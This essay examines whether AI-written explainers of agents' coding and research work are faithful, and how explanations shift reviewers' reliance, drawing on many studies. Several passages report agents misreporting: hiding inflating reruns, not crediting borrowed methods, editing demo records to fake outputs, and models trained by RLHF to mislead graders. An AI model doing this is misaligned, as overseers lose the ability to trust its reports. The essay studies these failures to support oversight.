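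Litt never looked at the Prolog debugger's code. Relying on an unchecked tool is fairly harmless when you are using it to find bugs. Litt could confirm the infinite loop by looking at the interpreter, and a wrong value in the debugger would have wasted some of his time. Using an unchecked tool to approve work is riskier, because the reviewer relies on it to reveal any problem. If the command center had left out a broken page, the move would have looked finished.

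A reviewer can check a disposable tool without reading all of its code, which would defeat the purpose. They can try the tool on an old version of the program with a bug they remember and see whether the bug shows up. They can ask for the raw data beside the display and compare a few entries, or open the new website in an ordinary browser. With the feature-flag editor, they can read the exported list before giving it to Claude, which takes seconds if they changed three settings.

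People may also keep a tool that they meant to throw away. Nierstrasz and Gîrba write that "Throwaway tools aren't", and Shihipar tends to keep HTML plans for reference and for agents to use when verifying the work. A saved page may be wrong once the code it describes has changed. If a team comes to depend on a debugger that one member generated in a minute, somebody will have to understand it when it breaks.

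## Whether the explainer is true to the work

A saved explainer goes out of date when the code changes, but it can also be wrong from the start. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Florian Herrengt describes a software team that keeps failing to fix the same bug. Someone asks the colleague who worked on the feature where its data comes from. The colleague doesn't know and asks Claude, which gives a very long answer, and neither of them knows whether any of it is true.

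Faithfulness is how closely an explainer matches the work it describes, taking into account what the explainer leaves out. Nothing enforces it automatically. If an agent gets a function's name wrong in a program, the program will usually fail to build or run, but a mistake in an explainer has no effect until a person acts on it. The model writes the explainer from whatever text it has available, which may include the code, the original request, its own plan and the session record. These sources can disagree, and a sentence in the explainer could come from any of them.

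### Four ways to be wrong

A model's explanation of the repair to MenuGen's payments might contain a false statement, such as that the script updated every old payment when it actually skipped those that matched more than one account. A reader can catch this error by comparing the statement with the code.

An omission is harder to catch, because every sentence in the explainer can be true. The model might write that the script added the permanent user ID to all the old payments with one clear match, and leave out the other payments. The reader would have no reason to suspect that some customers are still missing their credits. Even the diff may not reveal an omission, as in Toub's cleanup.

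A model can also describe what somebody intended instead of what the agent did. If the plan included a test for a customer with two email addresses but the agent never wrote it, a model that relies on the plan might report that the tests cover such customers. This false claim is especially believable because it is what the reviewer hoped to read, and comparing the explainer with the request would not expose it.

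Finally, the model that explains the work may make the same mistake as the model that did it. MenuGen's original code assumed that customers use the same email address everywhere. A model that makes the same assumption could accurately explain that the app matches payments by email address, but wrongly add that this is reliable.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a real example. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own work. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The failures were real and the report included them, so checking the report against the data would not have been enough without also asking why so many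 runs had returned no answer.

### Descriptions of pull requests

GitHub is the best place to measure how often agents misdescribe their work, because both the descriptions and the code are public. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 23,247 pull requests by five agents.

There were too many requests to read by hand, so the researchers gave each description a score from 0 to 1 based on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the file types it mentioned were among those changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task, such as fixing a bug. File types counted for 40% of the score, and length and wording for 30% each. Any score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. A description with full marks for length and wording would therefore still be a serious mismatch,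 at 0.6, if it got nothing for file types, perhaps because it mentioned new tests when no test file had changed.

The score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%. To test it, two of the researchers judged 600 requests themselves, counting partly accurate descriptions as matches. The score missed about 45% of the requests they considered clearly mismatched, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The 1.7% is therefore a rough count of glaring mismatches and a poor guide to how often descriptions get details wrong. For example, if an agent wrote that MenuGen now matched payments by user ID while the code still used email addresses, all three clues could look fine.

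The researchers then sorted 432 descriptions they had judged partly or completely mismatched. In 45%, the agent claimed changes that weren't in the code. In 22% it left out significant changes, and 19% were placeholders or boilerplate. Omissions were the most common problem in refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, and Toub's cleanup was much the same kind of work.

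The rate of serious mismatches ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. About three quarters of the Copilot mismatches that were sorted by type were descriptions claiming changes that weren't in the code. Many of these may be unfinished jobs. Copilot opens an empty pull request before it starts work, so if it stops early, it may leave behind a description of its plan and hardly any code. This explanation fits Gong and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers check that the diff isn't empty and watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers merged only eight of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests, so this kind of mismatch seems easy to spot.

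Omissions may be more likely to be accepted. They made up over half of the sorted mismatches for Cursor, another coding agent, and people accepted 68% of its flagged requests and 73% of the rest. This is weak evidence, since Cursor had only 31 flagged requests. Across all five agents, people accepted 28% of flagged requests and 80% of the rest, and the flagged requests they merged took 56 hours on average, compared with 16 for the others. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they note that this doesn't prove the descriptions were the cause.

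A description can match the code closely and still fail to explain it. In July, Willison (2026) published a complaint from a reviewer who had declared a moratorium on AI-written change descriptions on a team. The descriptions listed details anyone could see in the code but omitted the "higher-level framing" needed to understand what the code was broadly doing. Such descriptions would probably score highly on a metric that rewards length.

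### Agents' reports of their own research

To avoid this kind of omission, a model has to judge which facts matter, and current models are still unreliable at that. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

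Including everything doesn't solve the problem. In October, Epoch asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of the group's style, but the model produced a graph too cluttered to be useful. One of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart for the same task.

Epoch has also tested how agents report on a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip companies use to train AI. Neither came close to matching a technique that human researchers had recently published. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all, and Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

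The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary randomly between runs, so the best of many runs can look good even if the method is useless. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will on average score about three points higher than a typical run. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

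Both agents described in detail how their methods worked, even though the methods did little, and both barely acknowledged the existing research behind them. Owen and Bye fault the write-ups for leaving out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both, rather than for saying anything directly untrue. The researchers had to check every result themselves. This was a single research problem, so we can't infer from it how often agents write such reports, but it shows how misleading a report can be without containing an obvious lie.

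### Tying an explainer to evidence

An easy way to make an explainer more accurate is to stop the model from retyping code. A model that quotes a line writes it out token by token, and may produce a plausible line instead of the one in the file. When Willison asked Claude to explain the slide presentation app, he told it to use "sed or grep or cat", standard commands for printing text from files, so the commands copied the lines that Claude chose to show.

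Copying code by command prevents misquotations and puts false statements next to the evidence against them. In an explainer of MenuGen's old code, for example, the copied line would contain the email address even if the sentence above it referred to a user ID. Copying can also expose a change that the agent planned but didn't make, because there would be no code to copy. But the model can still leave out an important line, and the command will also copy any error that the code and the explanation share.

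A model can also link each claim to evidence, such as a line of code, a test result or a log entry. Readers can then check a suspicious statement without searching for its source. If the agent never wrote the test for customers with two addresses, the model has nothing suitable to link to, so it has to drop the claim or cite something irrelevant. Code2Figure, the diagram tool, checks its citations this way, and was much less accurate when the researchers removed the check.

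However, a report can have genuine links and still reach conclusions the evidence doesn't support. AIMultiple, an industry analyst that also sells AI automation, examined 32 submissions in which agents had produced a table of results and a report. Every row in the tables linked to a saved model response, and rerunning each agent's scoring program on these responses reproduced its table. But 22 of the 32 reports failed a panel's check for unsupported claims. AIMultiple also cautions that reproducing a table doesn't prove the saved responses are authentic.

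Links are most useful against false statements and descriptions of unfinished plans. They don't reveal omissions, because a missing claim has no link, but a program could find changes the explainer skipped by listing every changed line that no claim links to. This check would not have caught the files that Toub's agent never searched, because nothing in them had changed. Finding those files required searching the whole codebase for the old conditions, independently of the explainer.

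Copied code shows how a program is written, but the reader may also want to see it work. Showboat, which Claude used to explain the slide presentation app, can also document a demonstration. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents use it to demonstrate a new feature, adding each command they run, its actual output and any screenshots to a document. Rodney, a companion tool, lets the agent operate a web browser. With both tools, an agent could buy pictures from MenuGen as a customer with two email addresses, then show whether the credits appeared in the right account.

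Showboat inserts the output itself, so an agent that uses the tool properly can't claim that a failed command succeeded. But Willison has seen agents cheat by editing the document directly, which is easy because it is an ordinary Markdown file. pkg.go.dev's *showboat* (2026), the tool's page in a software directory, explains that someone can run all the code again and confirm that the outputs still match. An invented output would probably fail this check, but so would a genuine one that included the time of day. Willison isn't entirely convinced by the design of the checking command.

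Showboat also makes it easy to leave things out. It adds a command's output to the document even if the command fails, but the instructions for agents on pkg.go.dev suggest using a "pop" command to remove a failed entry. This keeps the document tidy, but it also means an agent could try a feature five times and show only the attempt that worked. Willison later made it possible to send each piece to a web page as the agent adds it, so a person watching the page might see failures before the agent removes them.

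Recorded runs of a program are good for catching false statements about what it does and descriptions of features that were planned but never built. They reveal an error shared by the program and its explainer only if someone chooses a case that exposes it, such as a customer with two email addresses.

A separate model can also compare the explainer with the work and list any contradictions. It should start in a new session, without the plan or conversation that may have misled the first model. It can catch false statements, including claims about changes the agent never made. It can also catch omissions if the missing facts are in the material it receives. Gong and colleagues recommend building automatic checks into the tools that open pull requests, to flag bad descriptions before reviewers spend time on them.

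A poor checker could easily waste more time than it saves. Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. It flagged 60% of the pull requests, but only 8% of its flags were correct in the sample the researchers had judged by hand, so reviewers would soon learn to ignore it.

The checker also needs to see the work behind the explainer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a test of agents that write scientific papers, warns that people can't trust one automated reviewer's verdict in isolation. The researchers found further failures when they added a review that considered the artifacts behind each paper. Similarly, a model that reads only an explainer can tell whether it is clear and consistent, but not whether it is true.

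The hardest errors for a separate model to catch are those it shares with the first. A new session of the same model will tend to make the same assumptions, and a model from another company may have learned them from similar training data. Models may also be biased when they judge their own work, since Hong found that they rated their own output above better human work. Checks that don't rely on a model would be more dependable, such as a timed run on a real machine or advice from someone who knows MenuGen's customers.

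### When the model gains from approval

These checks are easier to design if the errors are accidental. But companies train models partly by rewarding answers that people or automated graders approve of. A wrong answer that convinces the grader earns the same reward as a correct one, and may be easier to produce. Over many rounds of training, a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

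*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models that are now obsolete. It tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, on programming problems and questions about long texts. The training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People had only a few minutes to evaluate each answer, and they approved more of the wrong ones after the training.

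The incentive remains when an AI replaces the human grader. A model trained on an AI checker's approval may learn to write explainers that satisfy the checker instead of accurate ones. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it is a reason for caution in using an AI checker's approval as a reward.

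Epoch's research test gives firmer evidence that models will pursue a score in ways they know to be misleading. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both Fable 5 and Sol recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and did them anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The researchers think this was probably reward hacking, getting a high score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. They can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behavior. In either case, the write-ups alone would have misled a reader.

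Newer models also failed to give proper credit. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on the task by partly rebuilding the human researchers' technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which it had probably memorized from its training data. Astra searched the code it had been given for "SDPO", but did not disclose to readers that its method was based on earlier work.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and says it communicates transparently. It reports that, when using a computer, Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model it tested, including on tasks chosen to provoke bad behavior. These results don't contradict each other, because a model can be careful about what it does on someone's computer and still be careless about giving credit in a report. But a good score on computer use is weak evidence about how well a model gives credit.

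Owen and Bye learned about the reruns and the borrowed ideas partly from the models' written reasoning. People may not be able to rely on written reasoning for much longer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A model that has learned to win approval is more likely than one that merely has poor judgment to leave out whatever would lead a reviewer to reject its work. This weakens every remedy that lets the agent choose the evidence. An agent could copy real code, link all of its claims and record a genuine run without mentioning that the previous nine runs had failed. To catch that, reviewers need a record that the agent can't edit or select from, such as a log kept by the computers that run the experiments. A complete list of training runs would have exposed Sol's reruns even if Sol had never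 mentioned them, as long as somebody compared the list with the write-up.

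## How explanations change a reader's judgment

Even an honest explainer can make a reviewer worse at catching faulty work. A clear explanation tends to make people more willing to accept a model's output, including its mistakes.

Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called underreliance. An explainer can reduce one while increasing the other, and a reviewer's average accuracy won't reveal this. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 changes to MenuGen, of which 80 are good and 20 are faulty. These numbers are invented:

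| | Without an explainer | With an explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Faulty changes caught | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct judgments | 72% | 82% |

With the explainer, the reviewer makes ten more correct judgments but catches half as many faults. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a good change wastes some time, while accepting a faulty one could mean that customers pay for pictures they never get.

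Accepting a wrong answer can be a reasonable decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a person who is right 60% of the time using an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If that person is unsure, it makes sense to follow the AI, even in the rare case where it is wrong. Overreliance is a bigger problem when the reviewer could have caught the mistake.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people did oversight tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by agents. In one version, a model split each question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Groups of three raters got 62.5% of the questions right without this help and 64.5% with it. But on questions that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People often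 had little to do except review the model's answers. In a test of cultural knowledge, for example, the model had answered 96% of the smaller questions. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the drop.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar pattern. People who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the incorrect ones. Explanations made people follow the AI more, but reliance on incorrect predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so rushing alone doesn't explain the extra reliance.

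### Puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of help in three experiments with university students, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. Two of the experiments used puzzles in which students pick the missing panel that completes the pattern in a grid of shapes.

In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. The explanation was either a few lines of text or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had most affected the model's answer. Seeing the model's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37% to 50%, and it was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but it rose after the explanation.

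In the other puzzle experiment, 100 students, split into groups of 20, each solved ten puzzles. For the groups with AI help, the model was wrong on four of the ten. Cohen and colleagues counted how often students rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the correct one. Students who read a written explanation did this 16.2% of the time, while those who saw the probability the model gave each option did it 37.5% of the time.

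These figures are weaker evidence against fluent explanations than they seem, because they come from 13 recoveries in 80 attempts against 30 in 80. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, the differences between the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). Differences this large would occur about one time in 18 even if the kind of help didn't matter. The explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a program designed for these puzzles, so one group may have faced errors that were easier to spot.

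The third experiment suggests the opposite. In it, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5. The model was again wrong on four questions out of ten.

| What students saw with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
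| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the model's explanations were the most effective help on every measure, and students who read them did better than the model's own 60%. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is stronger than the evidence for the gain in recovery. The same test result appears in the paper for both, probably because of a copying error, but separate comparisons between the groups also support the gain in accuracy. Even with the explanations, students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

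Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single kind of help works best for every task. One possible reason is that a logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them directly, while someone reading about a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. Another is that the probabilities were less useful for the logic questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. But the experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so the results can't show which of these reasons matters most.

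### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

An explanation usually combines evidence with a conclusion about what the evidence shows. Researchers at Google DeepMind study "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people oversee AI, even AI that outperforms them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), they tested which parts of an explanation help people by asking participants recruited online to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate.

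An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, more than people did. Its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest.

They then tested nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. The AI had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict, so the researchers could show or hide each part. People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Only the version that showed the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences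 the AI had judged correctly, and accuracy on the others was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help. In a larger follow-up, combining the AI's confident verdicts with judgments by people who had seen the evidence was 91.3% accurate overall.

After more practice, the same pool of people had become much better at fact-checking on their own. When the researchers tested them again, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output now made them less accurate. A team that finds a helpful format for its explainers may therefore need to retest it once reviewers have more experience.

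In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for people checking facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. They gave 162 people either the whole article, three relevant paragraphs or an explanation written by a language model. Those with the explanation were fastest, taking about 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 for those with the paragraphs and 46 for those with the article. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only 70% were right. The reported averages imply that they caught about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with roughly 74% for people with the article and 81% for those with the paragraphs.

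Those explanations were biased because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. They had also told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The result is therefore a better guide to how readers respond to an agent defending its own work than to an independent check. Participants also couldn't open the article to look for what the explanation had left out, whereas a code reviewer can usually read the code.

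One remedy is to ask the model for arguments on both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people answers to exam problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. The reported scores imply that people who saw only the answer rejected about 47% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an argument that the answer was right rejected 42%, and those who read arguments for and against it rejected 53%.

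Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided version, but with it people caught only about six more of the hundred or so wrong answers than with no explanation. Google DeepMind's researchers also showed people two opposing arguments, which neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments. Asking an agent for the best argument against merging its change takes little effort and may be worth doing, but these results don't suggest that it will help reviewers catch many more faults.

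### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify an AI's answer. For example, if an AI claims that a maze has a way out, you would have to solve the maze to check the claim. If it also draws a path, you only have to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Most explanations don't let a reader verify the AI's answer. A model might call a film review positive and highlight the phrase "the special effects wowed me". The phrase is in the review, but the review may go on to call the film terrible. By contrast, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify his birthplace.

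Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. In all five where they did, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld had to decide for themselves which explanations allowed checking. Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result fits their sorting poorly, because they put written explanations of logic questions among those that can't be checked. A better explanation of the same kind of question may be easier to check.

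The theory also helps explain why omissions are hard to catch. A drawn path can prove that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, you need to compare the path to that exit with the paths to the other two. For the same reason, a list of changed files couldn't show that Toub's agent had found every old condition.

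Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right. To test whether that effort affects overreliance, they ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with an error rate of one in five. In some versions it also highlighted a path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

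In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance, because following a line took much less effort than searching the maze. Giving the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace every step themselves. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent.

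Making the mistake obvious helped most. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong suggestion. But the researchers knew where to change the color because they had programmed the mistakes, and a model explaining its own work usually can't identify where it went wrong.

A newer test suggests that rewriting an explanation may not make errors easier to find. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' justifications help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and equal weight to questions the judge got right and those the judge got wrong without the justification. A judge who accepts every answer therefore scores no better than one who guesses.

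More accurate models tended to do worse on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing justifications. Changing the style didn't help, nor did adding careful statements of confidence. Two methods did help, and both gave the judge new information. One, for math problems, compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. The other, for factual questions, added the results of an outside fact-check.

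Most of the judges in Zhu and colleagues' study were AI models. Layout probably matters more to people than to models, because people get tired and lose their place, and Zhou and colleagues found that people spotted more errors when an interactive page displayed the same faulty solutions more clearly. But Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students, who judged 84% of the answers correctly without a justification and 81% with one. This group is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

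*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve a decision without letting people verify the particular answer, by helping them make better use of what they already know. For example, if an explainer warns that the agent often mishandles payments, a reviewer who knows how MenuGen's customers behave has a reason to look closely at that part of the code. Fok and Weld's theory is still a good guide to explaining a particular change, but a reviewer may also benefit from knowing how often the agent gets that kind of change wrong.

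### The illusion of understanding

People are often bad at noticing when they don't understand something, so readers can't rely on that awareness to protect themselves. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand how something works better than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood things such as zippers and can openers, then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of these things worked, including what causes each step. After writing, they rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

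*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who has tried MenuGen knows that paying for pictures adds credits to an account. This can feel like understanding the payment system, even if they don't know how the app decides whose account to credit. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* similarly warns that people who see what happens in a video may assume they also understand why. Karpathy's top-ranked format may therefore be one of the easiest to overestimate.

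Easy access to AI could also strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that people may feel they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI. A programmer who can get an explainer of any file within a minute may feel familiar with a codebase they have hardly read.

Readers' own ratings are a poor test of an explainer because they can go up without any improvement in what people know. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of how well they understood an AI's decisions and how much they trusted it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI after reading explanations of it, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

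Writing an explanation can reveal gaps in a reviewer's understanding, because a vague feeling of understanding isn't enough to write the next step. A reviewer who tries to explain MenuGen's repair might write that the app "finds the customer's payment" and then realize that they don't know how. They then know which part of the code to read, though writing the explanation hasn't given them the answer.

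Explaining a program tests the reviewer's understanding only if the reviewer does the explaining. Someone who has just read a good explainer can repeat its sentences without being able to apply them, so it is better for the reviewer to write a short explanation before opening the explainer, or to predict what the program will do in a case the explainer doesn't mention.

### Designing explainers that people can check

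An explainer for a reviewer should probably put the evidence before any verdict, or leave the verdict out. For MenuGen's repair, it could start with a recorded test purchase and a list of the old payments that the script had skipped. Opening with the claim that the repair is complete and safe to merge would save time if the claim were true, but would make the reviewer more likely to miss the problem if it were false. Someone who only wants to learn how the new system works has less reason to avoid conclusions, since they aren't deciding whether to approve it.

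Explainers could also make gaps as visible as the blue path in the maze. Ordinary software can record which lines of code the tests ran, so a page could color the lines they didn't run. This doesn't depend on the model noticing its own mistake, though a line that a test has run can still be wrong. A model's stated confidence is a less dependable warning unless the team has checked that the model is usually less confident when it is wrong.

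It makes sense to explain changes that are hard to check. If a change only adds a missing comma, the diff is quicker to read than an explanation, and the maze experiments suggest that the explanation would make little difference. Explaining a change to how the app matches payments is more useful, because the reviewer would otherwise have to trace a payment through several files.

To find out whether its explainers help, a team could plant known faults in copies of old pull requests and have some reviewers judge them with an explainer and others without. Most of the changes should be good, as they are in normal work. The model should write each explainer without being told about the planted fault, since it wouldn't be told about a real one. The team should count the faults reviewers catch separately from the good changes they reject.

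## What people understand of work they delegated, and how quizzes test it

Planted faults can also show how well people understand code they produced themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig had 35 students, academics and professional developers look for faults in three small Java programs. Each participant had written one program by hand, produced another with the help of an AI chat, and never seen the third.

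The programs were very short. One removed the line break at the end of a text, one turned percentages into grades, and one calculated invoices. The researchers said at first the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that participants wouldn't study their code unusually closely. An experimenter then planted four faults in each program the participant had produced and five in the unseen one, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition.

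| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People searched their handwritten code 20% faster than their AI-assisted code and found 11% more faults in it. The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as experience and task order. After this adjustment, people needed 22% less time per fault in handwritten code than in AI-assisted code (p = 0.043), but the size of this advantage is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1% to 38%. The advantage of AI-assisted code over unseen code was much clearer, at 52% less time per fault (p < 0.001).

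Memory explains some of this. Participants said they recognized 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. Someone who remembers the original code can notice that a plus has become a minus without understanding the calculation.

People took about 25 minutes to write a program by hand and 15 with AI. This saving far exceeded the extra half minute they then spent searching for faults, though they also missed more of them. But each task involved writing a single method, a small unit of code that someone can reread in a minute or two, and some participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs.

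The AI was a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, running on the researchers' own hardware with its reasoning mode turned off. In ten trials, it never wrote a correct grade calculator on the first try when given only the task description, so participants probably had to work out what was wrong. A stronger model would leave them less to work out, so they might learn less. But Oertel and colleagues note that a stronger model might write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand.

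People who kept more of the model's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find faults. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new tool when AI helps them use it. They gave 52 people, most of them freelance or professional developers, two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

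According to Anthropic, which supported the research, people with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and people without it averaged 67%. The paper also reports a statistically significant gap of 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with the assistant weren't significantly faster, partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to it.

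The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice.

The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six styles:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
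|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

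The most encouraging result for explainers is in the last row, because these people let the AI do the work and then worked to understand it. But there were only two of them. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with. Still, people who asked about concepts or requested explanations scored about as well as those who had no AI, so using AI doesn't have to prevent learning.

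### Understanding a program that an agent built

A person overseeing an agent has to understand one particular program, whereas knowledge of Trio is useful in many. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming* with 54 computer science students. The students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe, on a five-by-five board where each player places two symbols per turn. One group used an agent that edited their files and summarized its changes. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

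The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs. Some tested their memory of the code. Others showed a snippet and asked what it was for or how the game would behave if someone changed it.

The students with the agent had built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions (p < 0.002), even though they could review diffs and read the agent's summaries. They did worse at saying what their code was for, as well as on questions that seem unimportant for oversight, such as which of two equivalent snippets was in the program.

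This mattered in practice when the students had to add colored symbols, a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group started with better programs but didn't do much better on the additions. Once the researchers accounted for how good the starting programs were, it did worse.

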